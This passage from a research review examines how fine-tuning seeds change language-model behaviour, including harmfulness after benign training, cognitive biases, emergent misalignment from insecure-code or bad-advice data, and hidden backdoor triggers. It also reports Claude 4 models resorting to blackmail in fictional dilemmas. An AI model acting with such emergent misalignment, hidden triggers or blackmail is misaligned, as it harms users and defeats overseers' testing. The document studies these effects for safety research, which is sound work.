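The size of the increase depended on the seed. The widest range was among copies of Llama-3.2-1B trained on Dolly for four epochs, which scored from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests. Fraser and colleagues give figures only for this range and plot the others. Five scores with a range of 9 points must have a standard deviation between about 3.2 and 4.9 points, so the standard deviation in the other groups is also at most about 4.9 points.

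Part of the 9-point range may come from the test rather than training. Fraser and colleagues tested each copy at two temperatures, settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. The extreme case appears to come from the higher temperature, 0.7, at which the same copy can fulfil a request once and refuse it the next time. These random choices are independent between requests, so they give the score a standard deviation of at most √(0.78 × 0.22/440), or 2.0 points. Five tests of one unchanged copy would have an expected range of at most 4.6 points.

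The real sampling noise is probably lower, because models answer most harmful requests consistently. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four instruction-tuned models 20 times each, varying the temperature and the sampling seed. Depending on the model, the response changed between refusal, partial help and full help on 18% to 28% of the prompts. If only 28% of the 440 requests could change, the standard deviation of the noise would be at most 1.3 points. Most of the 9-point range therefore probably comes from training. But this range is the widest among 20 combinations of model, data and epoch, so it overstates the typical effect.

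At temperature zero, sampling noise disappears and the remaining differences come from training, but they may not all come from the seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work showing that training runs can diverge even when every seed is fixed, because some hardware operations don't give exactly the same result each time.

After normalisation, the extreme case has a spread of about 0.08 to 0.12, compared with 0.43 for BERT-base on subject-object swap. But the Llama copies may not have agreed more about any particular kind of request, because the score averages over 44 categories and can hide large differences within one, as the overall HANS score did. Two copies with the same total may also fulfil different requests, as BERT copies with equal scores answered different examples correctly.

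The experiment can't compare sizes within a family, because Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B come from different developers and differ in many ways besides size. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but they link to the names of the versions released without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, some of the increase in harmfulness may come from the models learning to answer requests at all.

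Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned five copies of GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca through OpenAI's service. On average, the copies became less harmful than the original, but their scores again varied widely. OpenAI's training log listed a safety check, and Fraser and colleagues suspect further moderation during training or use, so the result reflects OpenAI's safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI has not published the model's size.

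The content of the training data had a clearer effect than the seed. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with answers from Llama-3.2-1B itself, the fine-tuned copies were much less harmful, again averaged over five seeds. The model and data determined whether harmfulness rose in these experiments, and the seed affected the size of the increase. Deliberately harmful data can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes behaviour well beyond that task.

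### Cognitive biases in twelve fine-tuned models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) compared the effect of the seed with those of pretraining and the fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction data sets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three seeds, which gave twelve models. They used LoRA and about 350,000 examples. Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan combines more than a thousand language tasks.

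They tested these models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. Thirty of the tests compare answers to two versions of a question. In the test for anchoring, for instance, the model chooses how much of a resource to allocate, and one version first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is

k(a₁ − a₂)/max(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ is the answer to the neutral version, a₂ is the answer to the other version, and k is 1 or −1 depending on the direction in which the bias should push. A score of 0 means no shift. Positive scores mean a shift in the expected direction, up to 1, and negative scores mean the opposite, down to −1. Each of the 30 biases has 1,000 test cases.

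The next table shows the average standard deviation over the 32 biases, the bias that varied most, and the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model and instruction data | Average standard deviation of bias scores | Bias that varied most, by seed | MMLU, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, Tulu-2 | 0.10 | Preferring the status quo: −0.53, −0.44, 0.27 | 45%, 46%, 45% |
| OLMo-7B, Flan | 0.08 | Giving more weight to negative information: 0.61, 0.02, 0.20 | 47%, 47%, 47% |
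| T5-11B, Flan | 0.13 | Overvaluing what one owns: 0.34, −0.37, −0.51 | 51%, 51%, 51% |
| T5-11B, Tulu-2 | 0.09 | Seeking irrelevant information: −0.38, 0.38, 0.13 | 48%, 46%, 47% |

Across seeds, MMLU scores stayed within 2 points, but some biases changed direction. The paper treats bias scores between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero. In at least 8 of the 120 combinations of the 30 main biases with the four groups, one seed scored above that range and another scored below it.

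On average, the gap between how much bias and knowledge scores vary across seeds is smaller than these examples suggest. Itzhak and colleagues found that bias scores varied only slightly more than MMLU scores when they calculated MMLU separately for 17 subject areas. The total MMLU score averages over those areas, so changes in different subjects partly cancel out. Bias scores also run from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the MMLU scale.

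### How much the pretrained model explains

Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 bias scores as a point in space and tested whether similar models grouped together better by pretrained model or by instruction data. They used several measures, including the silhouette score, which is 1 for compact, well-separated groups and around 0 when the groups overlap. Grouping by pretrained model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, which was statistically significant. Grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. They conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining.

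That conclusion holds for pretraining compared with instruction data, but the clustering doesn't measure how much of the variation comes from the seed. This can be calculated from the published scores. For each bias, the squared differences among the twelve scores can be divided between the pretrained model, the instruction data, the particular combination of the two, and the three seeds within each group. Summed over all 32 biases, the shares are roughly as follows.

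| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 20% |
| Instruction data | 13% |
| Particular combination of model and data | 11% |
| Seed | 56% |

The seed accounts for more of the variation than the other three sources together. Averages over three seeds differ by chance, so a factor with no effect would appear to explain about 7% of the variation. The seed's true share is therefore probably even higher. If we subtract that 7% from the shares of the pretrained model and the instruction data, the pretrained model explains about twice as much, which supports the paper's ranking of the two.

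The pretrained model seems to determine some biases. In the framing test, which checks whether wording changes a decision, the six OLMo copies scored between 0.32 and 0.66, and the six T5 copies between −0.06 and 0.29. For belief bias on valid arguments, every OLMo copy had a negative score and every T5 copy a positive one. Itzhak and colleagues had selected belief bias because the developers' own versions of the two models differed on it, so it isn't typical. For many other biases, knowing the pretrained model would help little in predicting a new copy's score.

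OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in the text they learned from, so "pretraining" here covers all three. The experiment also has only one pretraining run of each model. For both reasons, it can't show that more pretraining would make copies agree more. T5-11B, the larger model, had an average spread of 0.13 and 0.09 on the two data sets, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for OLMo-7B, but the models differ in too many other ways for this to be a good test of size.

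Itzhak and colleagues found the same ranking in six publicly available models based on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, with silhouette scores of 0.096 for grouping by pretraining and 0.014 for grouping by instruction data. This replication is weak support on its own, because six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a given split would score highest by chance 10% of the time.

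Averaging over seeds recovered part of a stable pattern. The mean bias scores of three copies correlated with those of the developers' version at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The paper interprets this as evidence that seeds change how strongly a bias appears rather than the underlying tendency, but its causal model already includes that distinction. Averaging also doesn't remove the variation for a user, who gets only one copy.

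### Seed noise in a model with 36 billion weights

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* measured seed noise in a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 36 billion weights but uses only about 4 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). The 2026 study fine-tuned the model with LoRA on about 59,000 Greek reasoning examples, using three seeds that changed both the data order and the starting values of the added matrices. It then tested the model on 1,000 Greek questions on mathematics, common sense and logic. The model always chose its most likely next token, so there was no sampling noise.

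| Seed | Average accuracy | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% |

The standard deviation of average accuracy was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect the study had measured from changing the data or the training recipe. The study calculated that it would need about 11 seeds per version to reliably detect its largest difference, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points.

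Two copies were almost equal and the third was much worse, so the seeds may lead to two kinds of outcome rather than a continuous range. In one comparison of logic scores, a new seed cut the share of true statements that a copy labelled "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the copy had started to answer "unknown" instead. Its results on the other two labels stayed the same. The two kinds of outcome may differ by a shift like this, which resembles the choice between rules in HANS more than a general loss of ability.

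Other behaviours hardly varied. All three copies reasoned in Greek, which the base model never did, and their reasoning was typically 132 to 152 words long. The use of Greek was at its ceiling, so its stability is weak evidence, but reasoning length could have varied much more. The reasoning examples demonstrated both behaviours consistently, which may explain why they varied so little across seeds.

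The variation in these results is closer to in-distribution noise than to the variation seen on a test like HANS, because the training data covered the same subjects as the questions. The study also retrained only one configuration of one model with new seeds. It leaves open whether using a different part of the network for each token makes the model more sensitive to the seed.

### Varying size and seed together

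A direct test would fine-tune several sizes of one model with many seeds and measure behaviour outside the training data. Related experiments each omit part of this test. Fehlauer and colleagues varied both size and seed, but only in pretraining. Their runs agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare words and words that carry more of the content. If fine-tuned models behave similarly, average agreement across seeds could improve with scale while the models still disagree in unusual situations.

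*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* included models of different sizes but ran extra seeds only on Llama-2. For those seeds it measured accuracy on the training task, so adding seeds for the smaller GPT-2 would still not have shown whether size makes behaviour more consistent out of distribution.

Cost alone doesn't explain the lack of a direct test for smaller models. Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 to fine-tune one copy of GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca. At that price, fine-tuning with 18 seeds at each of two model sizes would cost about $630. If scores are roughly normally distributed, that many seeds would give about an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference in standard deviation between the sizes.

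## Emergent misalignment and hidden triggers across fine-tuning seeds

Emergent misalignment is a broad change in behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow, flawed task. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may also start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the effect in GPT-4o in 2025. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on twelve open models with 4 to 671 billion weights, eleven of them with two seeds. The average effect was stronger in larger models, but the difference between seeds did not clearly rise or fall with size.

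### What the training data leave open

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. Because every example is a coding request, the data fit both a narrow rule (write insecure code) and a broad one (behave harmfully in general). We can only tell which rule a fine-tuned copy of the model learned by asking it questions on other subjects.

The implied intent of the code matters. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

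The measured rate also depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment, they got 7.5% on the same eight questions, compared with 0.2% for a copy trained on secure code. The gap between 20% and 7.5% could come from the seed, the judging or a change in OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the two averages aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

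Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that models adopt the broad rule because pretraining teaches them to imitate many characters, including malicious ones, and training on bad answers strengthens the characters likely to give such answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features, and found one that activates on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned copies behave better. If this explanation is right, every fine-tuned copy starts with the same malicious characters, which should make different seeds more likely to end up with the broad rule.

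In Qwen2.5-14B, Nadaf identified a small set of internal directions before any harmful training, and blocking them during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. This also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may simply have prevented learning in general. The 27.7% pools three seeds, and its 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6% reflects the choice of prompts, so neither measures how much the seeds differed. The average could come from three models near 28%, or from one at 83% and two at zero.

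### Two seeds for each open model

Schreiber and Goldstein trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, using LoRA and 5,400 examples. Each copy then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's, which accounts for the fact that even harmless fine-tuning can make a model less safe.

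The table gives the effect for the eleven models with two seeds. An asterisk marks an effect that differs significantly from zero.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Mean | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* | 3.74 | 1.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* | 1.82 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* | 1.12 | 0.19 |
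| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* | 1.53 | 1.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37* | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 | −0.97 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

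When GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama with one seed are included with these models, the correlation between model size and mean effect is 0.67. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that the few largest models may drive the correlation, and that model family could explain part of it. GPT-4o's size, 200 billion parameters, is also an outside estimate.

The difference between a model's two seeds ranges from 0.19 to 1.36 in models above 200 billion weights and from 0.04 to 1.07 in the others. With only two seeds, the standard deviation (the difference divided by √2) is an extremely rough estimate. One model's standard deviation would have to be about 25 times another's before chance became an unlikely explanation. The experiment gives some evidence that size raises the mean, but almost none about whether it changes the spread across seeds.

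### Inconsistent results or noisy tests

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, where it was significant with both seeds. They call it inconsistent in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Base, where it was significant with only one. But a significant result with one seed and a non-significant result with the other don't establish that the seeds differ. For Llama-3.1-70B, the non-significant p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

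The published p-values allow a rough check on whether the gaps between seeds exceed sampling noise. For one seed of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, an effect of 1.34 with a p-value of 0.205 implies a standard error of about 1.06. The other seed's standard error is about 0.89. The difference between the two then has a standard error of about 1.4, so the gap of 0.95 could easily be noise. On similar assumptions, the gaps for Llama-3.1-70B and, narrowly, Qwen3-30B-Base are also within the noise. This calculation probably overstates the noise, because it treats variation between prompts as chance even though the copies completed the same prompts.

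The three inconsistent models all appear to lack instruction tuning, and at least one produced few usable answers. Schreiber and Goldstein left out completions the judge classed as code. If all 720 completions per copy had been usable, the standard error of an effect on a ten-point scale couldn't have exceeded 0.26. A standard error of 1.06 means at least one of the two copies had at most about 45 usable completions.

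Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct provides better evidence that the seed matters, although the paper lists it as showing no emergent misalignment. Training on insecure code made it slightly less aligned than its control with one seed and slightly more aligned with the other. The two seeds differ by 0.70, or about 2.8 standard errors. For DeepSeek-V3.1, they differ by 1.36, which is also too much to be sampling noise unless the exclusions removed most of the completions. Both DeepSeek copies became clearly misaligned, so the seed affected how strong the effect was but not whether it occurred.

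### When the effect appears

Two copies can end up with similar scores after different training histories. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout the roughly 40 training steps and identified the last one where the insecure copy was not significantly worse than its control. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, although the final effects were almost equal.

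Timing may also explain some of the inconsistent results. In the three models where only one run showed a significant effect, that run's last safe checkpoint came at step 28, 32 or 36. The effect had barely appeared when training ended, so the other run might have shown it too with a little more training.

The seed also changed how some models learned. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base kept its truthfulness with seed 100 until it had fully learned to write insecure code. With seed 200, the last checkpoint that kept it was step 3, when the model had made only 5.9% of its eventual progress on the coding task. Stopping training early would therefore have produced a model that had learned the task and kept its truthfulness with seed 100, but not with seed 200.

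Four models became significantly less truthful with both seeds, and five others did so with only one seed. The four were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and the two 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, so consistent results were not limited to large models here. Qwen3-235B, one of the two models with consistent results on the alignment test, became significantly less truthful with only one seed.

### Insecure code and bad advice

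Fine-tuning on bad advice produces emergent misalignment more reliably than fine-tuning on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found a significant effect in 7 of 23 comparisons after training on code, but in all 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice. The correlation between model size and mean effect was also higher for medical advice (0.90) than for code (0.67). Medical advice is closer than code to the subject of test questions about harm and safety, so part of this effect may just be the models learning the behaviour they were trained on.

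Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, using three seeds per data set. Every incorrect data set produced substantial misalignment, while the matching correct ones did not. The paper plots the seeds separately but focuses on comparing data sets. The consistency of this contrast shows that the data had a much clearer effect than the seed.

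Emergent misalignment also doesn't require hundreds of billions of weights. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues' *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a misalignment rate of 40% in models with as few as 14 billion weights, with 99% of answers still coherent. Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that only models above 200 billion weights were consistently affected therefore applies to their insecure-code recipe. Nadaf's 14-billion-weight model, when trained on insecure code, gave misaligned answers only 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, no more often than after training on the same code with an educational framing.

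### In-domain behaviour and training loss

Copies that look almost identical on the training task can differ widely elsewhere without having learned different rules. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe advice or flattery. They compared how often each model showed the behaviour in the trained subject and in other subjects. Across models and training settings, the two rates approximately followed

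Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p_in),

where p_in and p_out are the two rates and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The values of α and β depend on the pair of subjects.

Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.5. A copy that gives unsafe advice 97.7% of the time in the trained subject would give it 50% of the time in the other subject, and a copy at 99.9% would give it 71% of the time. The two copies would differ by about 2 points in-distribution and 21 points out of distribution, because their in-distribution rates are both close to 100%.

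This gives researchers a way to interpret differences between seeds. If the seed only changes how strongly a copy learns the unsafe behaviour, the copies should lie along one line. Copies well off the line would be better evidence that the seed changes how the behaviour generalises. Mukherjee and colleagues varied settings such as the learning rate and the amount of data, so their results don't show which of these a new seed changes. The line is also approximate. When they predicted unsafe behaviour in a model left out of the fit, the median R² (share of variance explained) was 0.67.

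Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that models with lower training loss on the narrow data usually showed more broad misalignment. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned. They found no meaningful example, and the apparent exceptions shrank as they collected more test answers. This differs from BERT, where copies with similar MNLI losses ended up in two regions with different HANS scores. But different seeds might still lead to solutions that the learning-rate schedules missed.

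### Hidden triggers

Standard tests can miss misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies: mixing the bad data with harmless data, fine-tuning afterwards on good examples, and adding instructions during training to produce the bad behaviour. With each remedy, a model could look aligned on standard tests but still give broadly misaligned answers when the prompt contained a trigger. The triggers were hard to predict.

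If every copy scores close to zero on the standard test, the small spread is a floor effect, as it was for BERT on passive sentences. The copies may still respond differently to the trigger, and testing more seeds wouldn't reveal those differences unless the test included the trigger.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the trigger never appears in the fine-tuning data and the model has to infer it. In principle, a copy that has inferred the trigger and one that hasn't can answer every training example equally well. The link Zhang and colleagues found between training loss and emergent misalignment may therefore not hold for inferred triggers. A developer would need to test each copy on the trigger, which requires already suspecting what it is.

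### All-or-nothing and graded outcomes

When each run either acquires a behaviour or doesn't, the share of runs that acquire it is more informative than the average rate. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) counted such runs in a different setting in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a model a trait such as superstitious optimism or flattery, then repeatedly trained fresh copies of the original model on answers from the previous generation. They counted a trait as amplified if its score had risen at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth generation or later.

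Amplification was rare, and it often disappeared with a new seed. When Roe and colleagues kept the first trained model and repeated the later generations with ten new seeds, the optimism trait grew in none of the ten runs (95% interval 0% to 31%) and the flattery trait grew in five (19% to 81%). These estimates are rough because there were only ten runs. When they also retrained the first model, neither trait grew. Roe and colleagues had chosen these cases because the trait had already grown once, so it would probably have grown less often in the reruns even if training were not unusually sensitive to the seed.

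These experiments also used very little data. The optimism trait grew after training on 24 initial examples and 30 or 40 new ones per generation, but faded when the initial set had 26. The score for another trait, a mystical and effusive tone, stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 new examples per generation. Self-training also lets a small early difference grow, because each generation learns from the previous one's answers, which doesn't happen in a single round of fine-tuning.

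The harmful-answer rates that Fraser and colleagues measured after harmless fine-tuning varied by degree. Even in their most variable group, the normalised spread was only about 0.1, whereas an all-or-nothing split would give about 1.

Emergent misalignment looks closer to the graded pattern in the strongest cases, such as DeepSeek-V3.1. Threshold-based labels can make it look more all-or-nothing than it is. Wang and colleagues also found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero, so a gradual internal change can come before an apparently sudden change in behaviour.

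### Seeds, services and chosen data

Single-seed experiments remain common. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), for example, which introduces a more detailed test of emergent misalignment, uses one seed per configuration and notes that its error bars leave out variation between training runs.

OpenAI's closed fine-tuning service returned only the final model, so Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't check when GPT-4o became misaligned. They could change the learning rate, however. Cutting it to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment while keeping 97.7% of the performance on the training task. A difference between two GPT-4o experiments may therefore come from the training settings rather than the seed.

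Small features of the data can also change the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, largely because of differences in response length. A comparison of seeds is reliable only if such features stay fixed.

Researchers have mostly used data that they knew or expected would produce a strong effect, which may hide when seeds matter most. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, 25% incorrect health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, while code required 75%. Copies may all become misaligned when trained well above these thresholds and all stay aligned when trained well below them. Results would then be most likely to differ across seeds near the threshold, as in the experiment on city positions, where only the models of middling quality varied much. Repeating the mixtures with many seeds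 at several model sizes would test this.

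## Three explanations and what each predicts for frontier models

Better-pretrained models agreed more across seeds on some sentences and less on others, so any explanation has to account for both results. There are three main candidates. The shared-bias explanation is that scale and pretraining give every copy of a model the same strong preferences, so copies fine-tuned with different seeds converge. The moving-peak explanation is that copies differ most while models are acquiring a behaviour, and the disagreement moves to harder behaviours as models improve. The open-choice explanation is that the training data leave some choices open at any scale, and copies keep differing on those.

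### The two-rule model

A simple model shows how the spread can rise and then fall while the mean only rises. Suppose every seed leads to one of two rules. A share q of seeds learns the intended rule and scores a on a diagnostic set, and the rest learn a shortcut and score b. The mean score is

b + q(a − b).

Each copy scores b plus either a − b or nothing. A yes-or-no outcome with probability q has a variance of q(1 − q), so the variance of the scores is

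q(1 − q)(a − b)².

The table uses a = 0.95 and b = 0.05. The last column gives the chance that ten seeds all learn the same rule.

| Share q with the intended rule | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised spread | Ten seeds all alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 35% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 90% |

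The standard deviation rises and then falls as q increases, peaking when half the seeds have learned each rule. The spread on HANS similarly rose and then fell as encoder size increased. At q = 0.99, the standard deviation of 9 points is a poor guide to individual copies, because nearly all of them are within 1 point of the mean and the rest are 89 points below it.

The normalised spread also falls, from 0.90 to 0.38, although the two rules are as far apart as before. At q = 0.99, most of the remaining error comes from ordinary mistakes by copies that learned the intended rule, and normalisation counts that error as possible variation between seeds. A low normalised spread therefore doesn't rule out a rare copy with a different rule.

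Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) report the closest fit in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per set-up. Most of their 6-layer models scored 100% on the test sentences by following the structural rule of English, while some scored 0% by always moving the first auxiliary. The 3-layer models don't fit, because each one applied the rules inconsistently and their scores therefore formed a single group around 70%.

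The hundred copies of BERT-base don't fit this explanation either. Their mean score on subject-object swap was 19%. If each copy followed one of two rules, scoring 95% or 5%, that mean would imply a standard deviation of 33 points and about 16 copies near 95%. The actual standard deviation was 17 points, and the best copy scored 66%. Even if the two rules scored 66% and 0%, the highest and lowest scores observed, the standard deviation would be 30 points. These copies differed by degree, as did the copies that became more harmful after harmless fine-tuning.

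A more realistic model would let copies with the same rule differ too. If their standard deviations are σₐ and σ_b, the variance becomes

q(1 − q)(a − b)² + qσₐ² + (1 − q)σ_b².

For BERT-base, the difference between the two loss regions, which corresponds to the first term, explained only about 29% of the variance on the lexical-overlap examples.

The explanations disagree about what happens to q. Let β be how strongly the pretrained model and the data together favour the intended rule, and let the seed add a random push with standard deviation τ. If that push is normally distributed and a copy learns the intended rule whenever the total is positive, then

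q = Φ(β/τ),

where Φ converts a position on a normal curve to a probability. A β/τ of 0 gives q = 0.50, while 1.64 gives 0.95 and 2.33 gives 0.99. β and τ are hypothetical quantities, but they make the disagreement precise. With a shared bias, β/τ moves far from zero as models grow, in either direction. With a moving peak, it starts below zero and crosses it at a different scale for each behaviour. With an open choice, it stays near zero however large the model is.

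### Shared bias

All fine-tuning runs of a public model start from the same weights, so any preference in those weights pushes every run the same way. The shared-bias explanation also assumes that scale and pretraining strengthen this preference faster than they strengthen the effect of the seed. The preference doesn't have to be correct. Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa agreed almost perfectly on some HANS sentences because they all made the same mistake.

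The best support for this explanation is that the normalised spread on subject-object swap halved from BERT-base to RoBERTa-base. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that agreement between pretraining runs rose late in training in the larger Pythia models they studied, which supports it too. The pattern was broadly the same when the models had to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, and its later phases also appeared in BERT models.

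On rare words, however, the Pythia runs' predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start. Untrained models give almost every word the same probability, so the runs agreed early on only because none had learned anything yet.

Pretraining seeds are indirect evidence about fine-tuning seeds, because they change the weights from which fine-tuning starts. The two kinds of variance can move in opposite directions as models grow, as they did in BERT. Pretraining runs that predicted text perfectly would all give the same probabilities, but several solutions can fit underspecified fine-tuning data equally well, so a better fit need not make fine-tuned copies more alike. Fehlauer and colleagues also tested only small models, on text like the training data.

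Work at Anthropic suggests that much larger models have shared defaults too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas. The models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, without the tools available in these tests. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about how AI characters behave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

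If that account is right, copies made from the same pretrained model should fall back on similar expectations. But these experiments changed the training data, so they measure how the data affects average behavior, not how much copies differ. Claude Sonnet 4 also took the harmful option in only 22% of trials across three kinds of dilemma, so a single copy can have a disposition that appears in some trials and not others.

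The T5 reward models are the hardest counterexample to explain, because larger models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model agreed on the best summary less often than smaller ones did. Their choices may depend on fine distinctions rather than on a choice between rules, which would make the conflict less serious. But a stronger shared preference should still have made those choices more alike.

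### A moving peak

The moving-peak explanation assumes that a model needs some minimum size and amount of data to learn a behaviour. Just above that minimum, whether a run succeeds depends on chance, while well above it nearly every run succeeds. Since some behaviours are harder to learn than others, copies of a strong model should agree on the easy ones and differ on those the model has only begun to learn.

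Zhao and colleagues tested this with models trained from scratch to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each size. They trained on lengths up to 35 and tested at length 40. The smallest models all failed the test. With three layers, or with two attention heads per layer, some runs did very well while others failed, and few fell in between. As size increased further, the share of successful runs rose gradually until most succeeded. A researcher who trained one model per size could have seen either a sudden jump or smooth progress, depending on the seed.

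They then tested pretrained Qwen2.5 models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, rather than repeating pretraining, and continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from the MMLU knowledge test. With 10% MMLU data, the 80 copies with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it had not learned the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least about 25%, the score for guessing. All 80 copies with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or higher.

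The larger model split in the same way when the mixture contained much less MMLU data. The disagreement had therefore moved to a harder condition rather than disappeared, as the moving-peak explanation predicts. The comparison is flawed, though, because Zhao and colleagues trained the larger model for five epochs and the smaller one for two, which may account for part of the larger model's advantage. Replacing whole layers with random values also disturbs a model more than a new fine-tuning seed usually does, and learning an answer format is different from choosing between two rules.

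Image models give a more direct example of copies that split after fine-tuning. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained models to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical, then tested them on different kinds of objects, using five seeds per set-up. The seeds fell into distinct groups only in the two set-ups that generalised best. One of the five runs scored far below the others in one set-up, and two of the five did in the other. The better set-up had a median above 96% on every new kind of object, so the median did not reveal the failure.

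This fits a behaviour that most but not all runs have acquired. But five seeds are too few to establish how often the failures occur, because one failure in five is compatible with a true rate between 0.5% and 72%.

The explanation also accounts for RoBERTa's mixed results, if its copies had mostly learned to handle subject-object swap but were only beginning to handle passives. But almost any result can fit after the fact, because a large spread can always count as a sign that the behaviour is still emerging. To test the explanation, researchers would have to predict where the spread will peak before measuring it.

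The strongest evidence against this explanation comes from a counting task that Zhao and colleagues also studied. Over part of the range of widths, wider models had lower mean accuracy because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. A larger model can therefore vary more across seeds than a smaller one. The 3-layer question models also fit the explanation poorly. Their mean of 70% would suggest that the behaviour was halfway to being learned, in which case their scores should have split into two groups, but they didn't.

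### Open choices

Greater size helps a model fit whichever rule it learns, but it doesn't provide information about which rule the developer wanted. If the data allow both rules and pretraining doesn't clearly favour either, the seed may still determine which rule the model learns at any scale.

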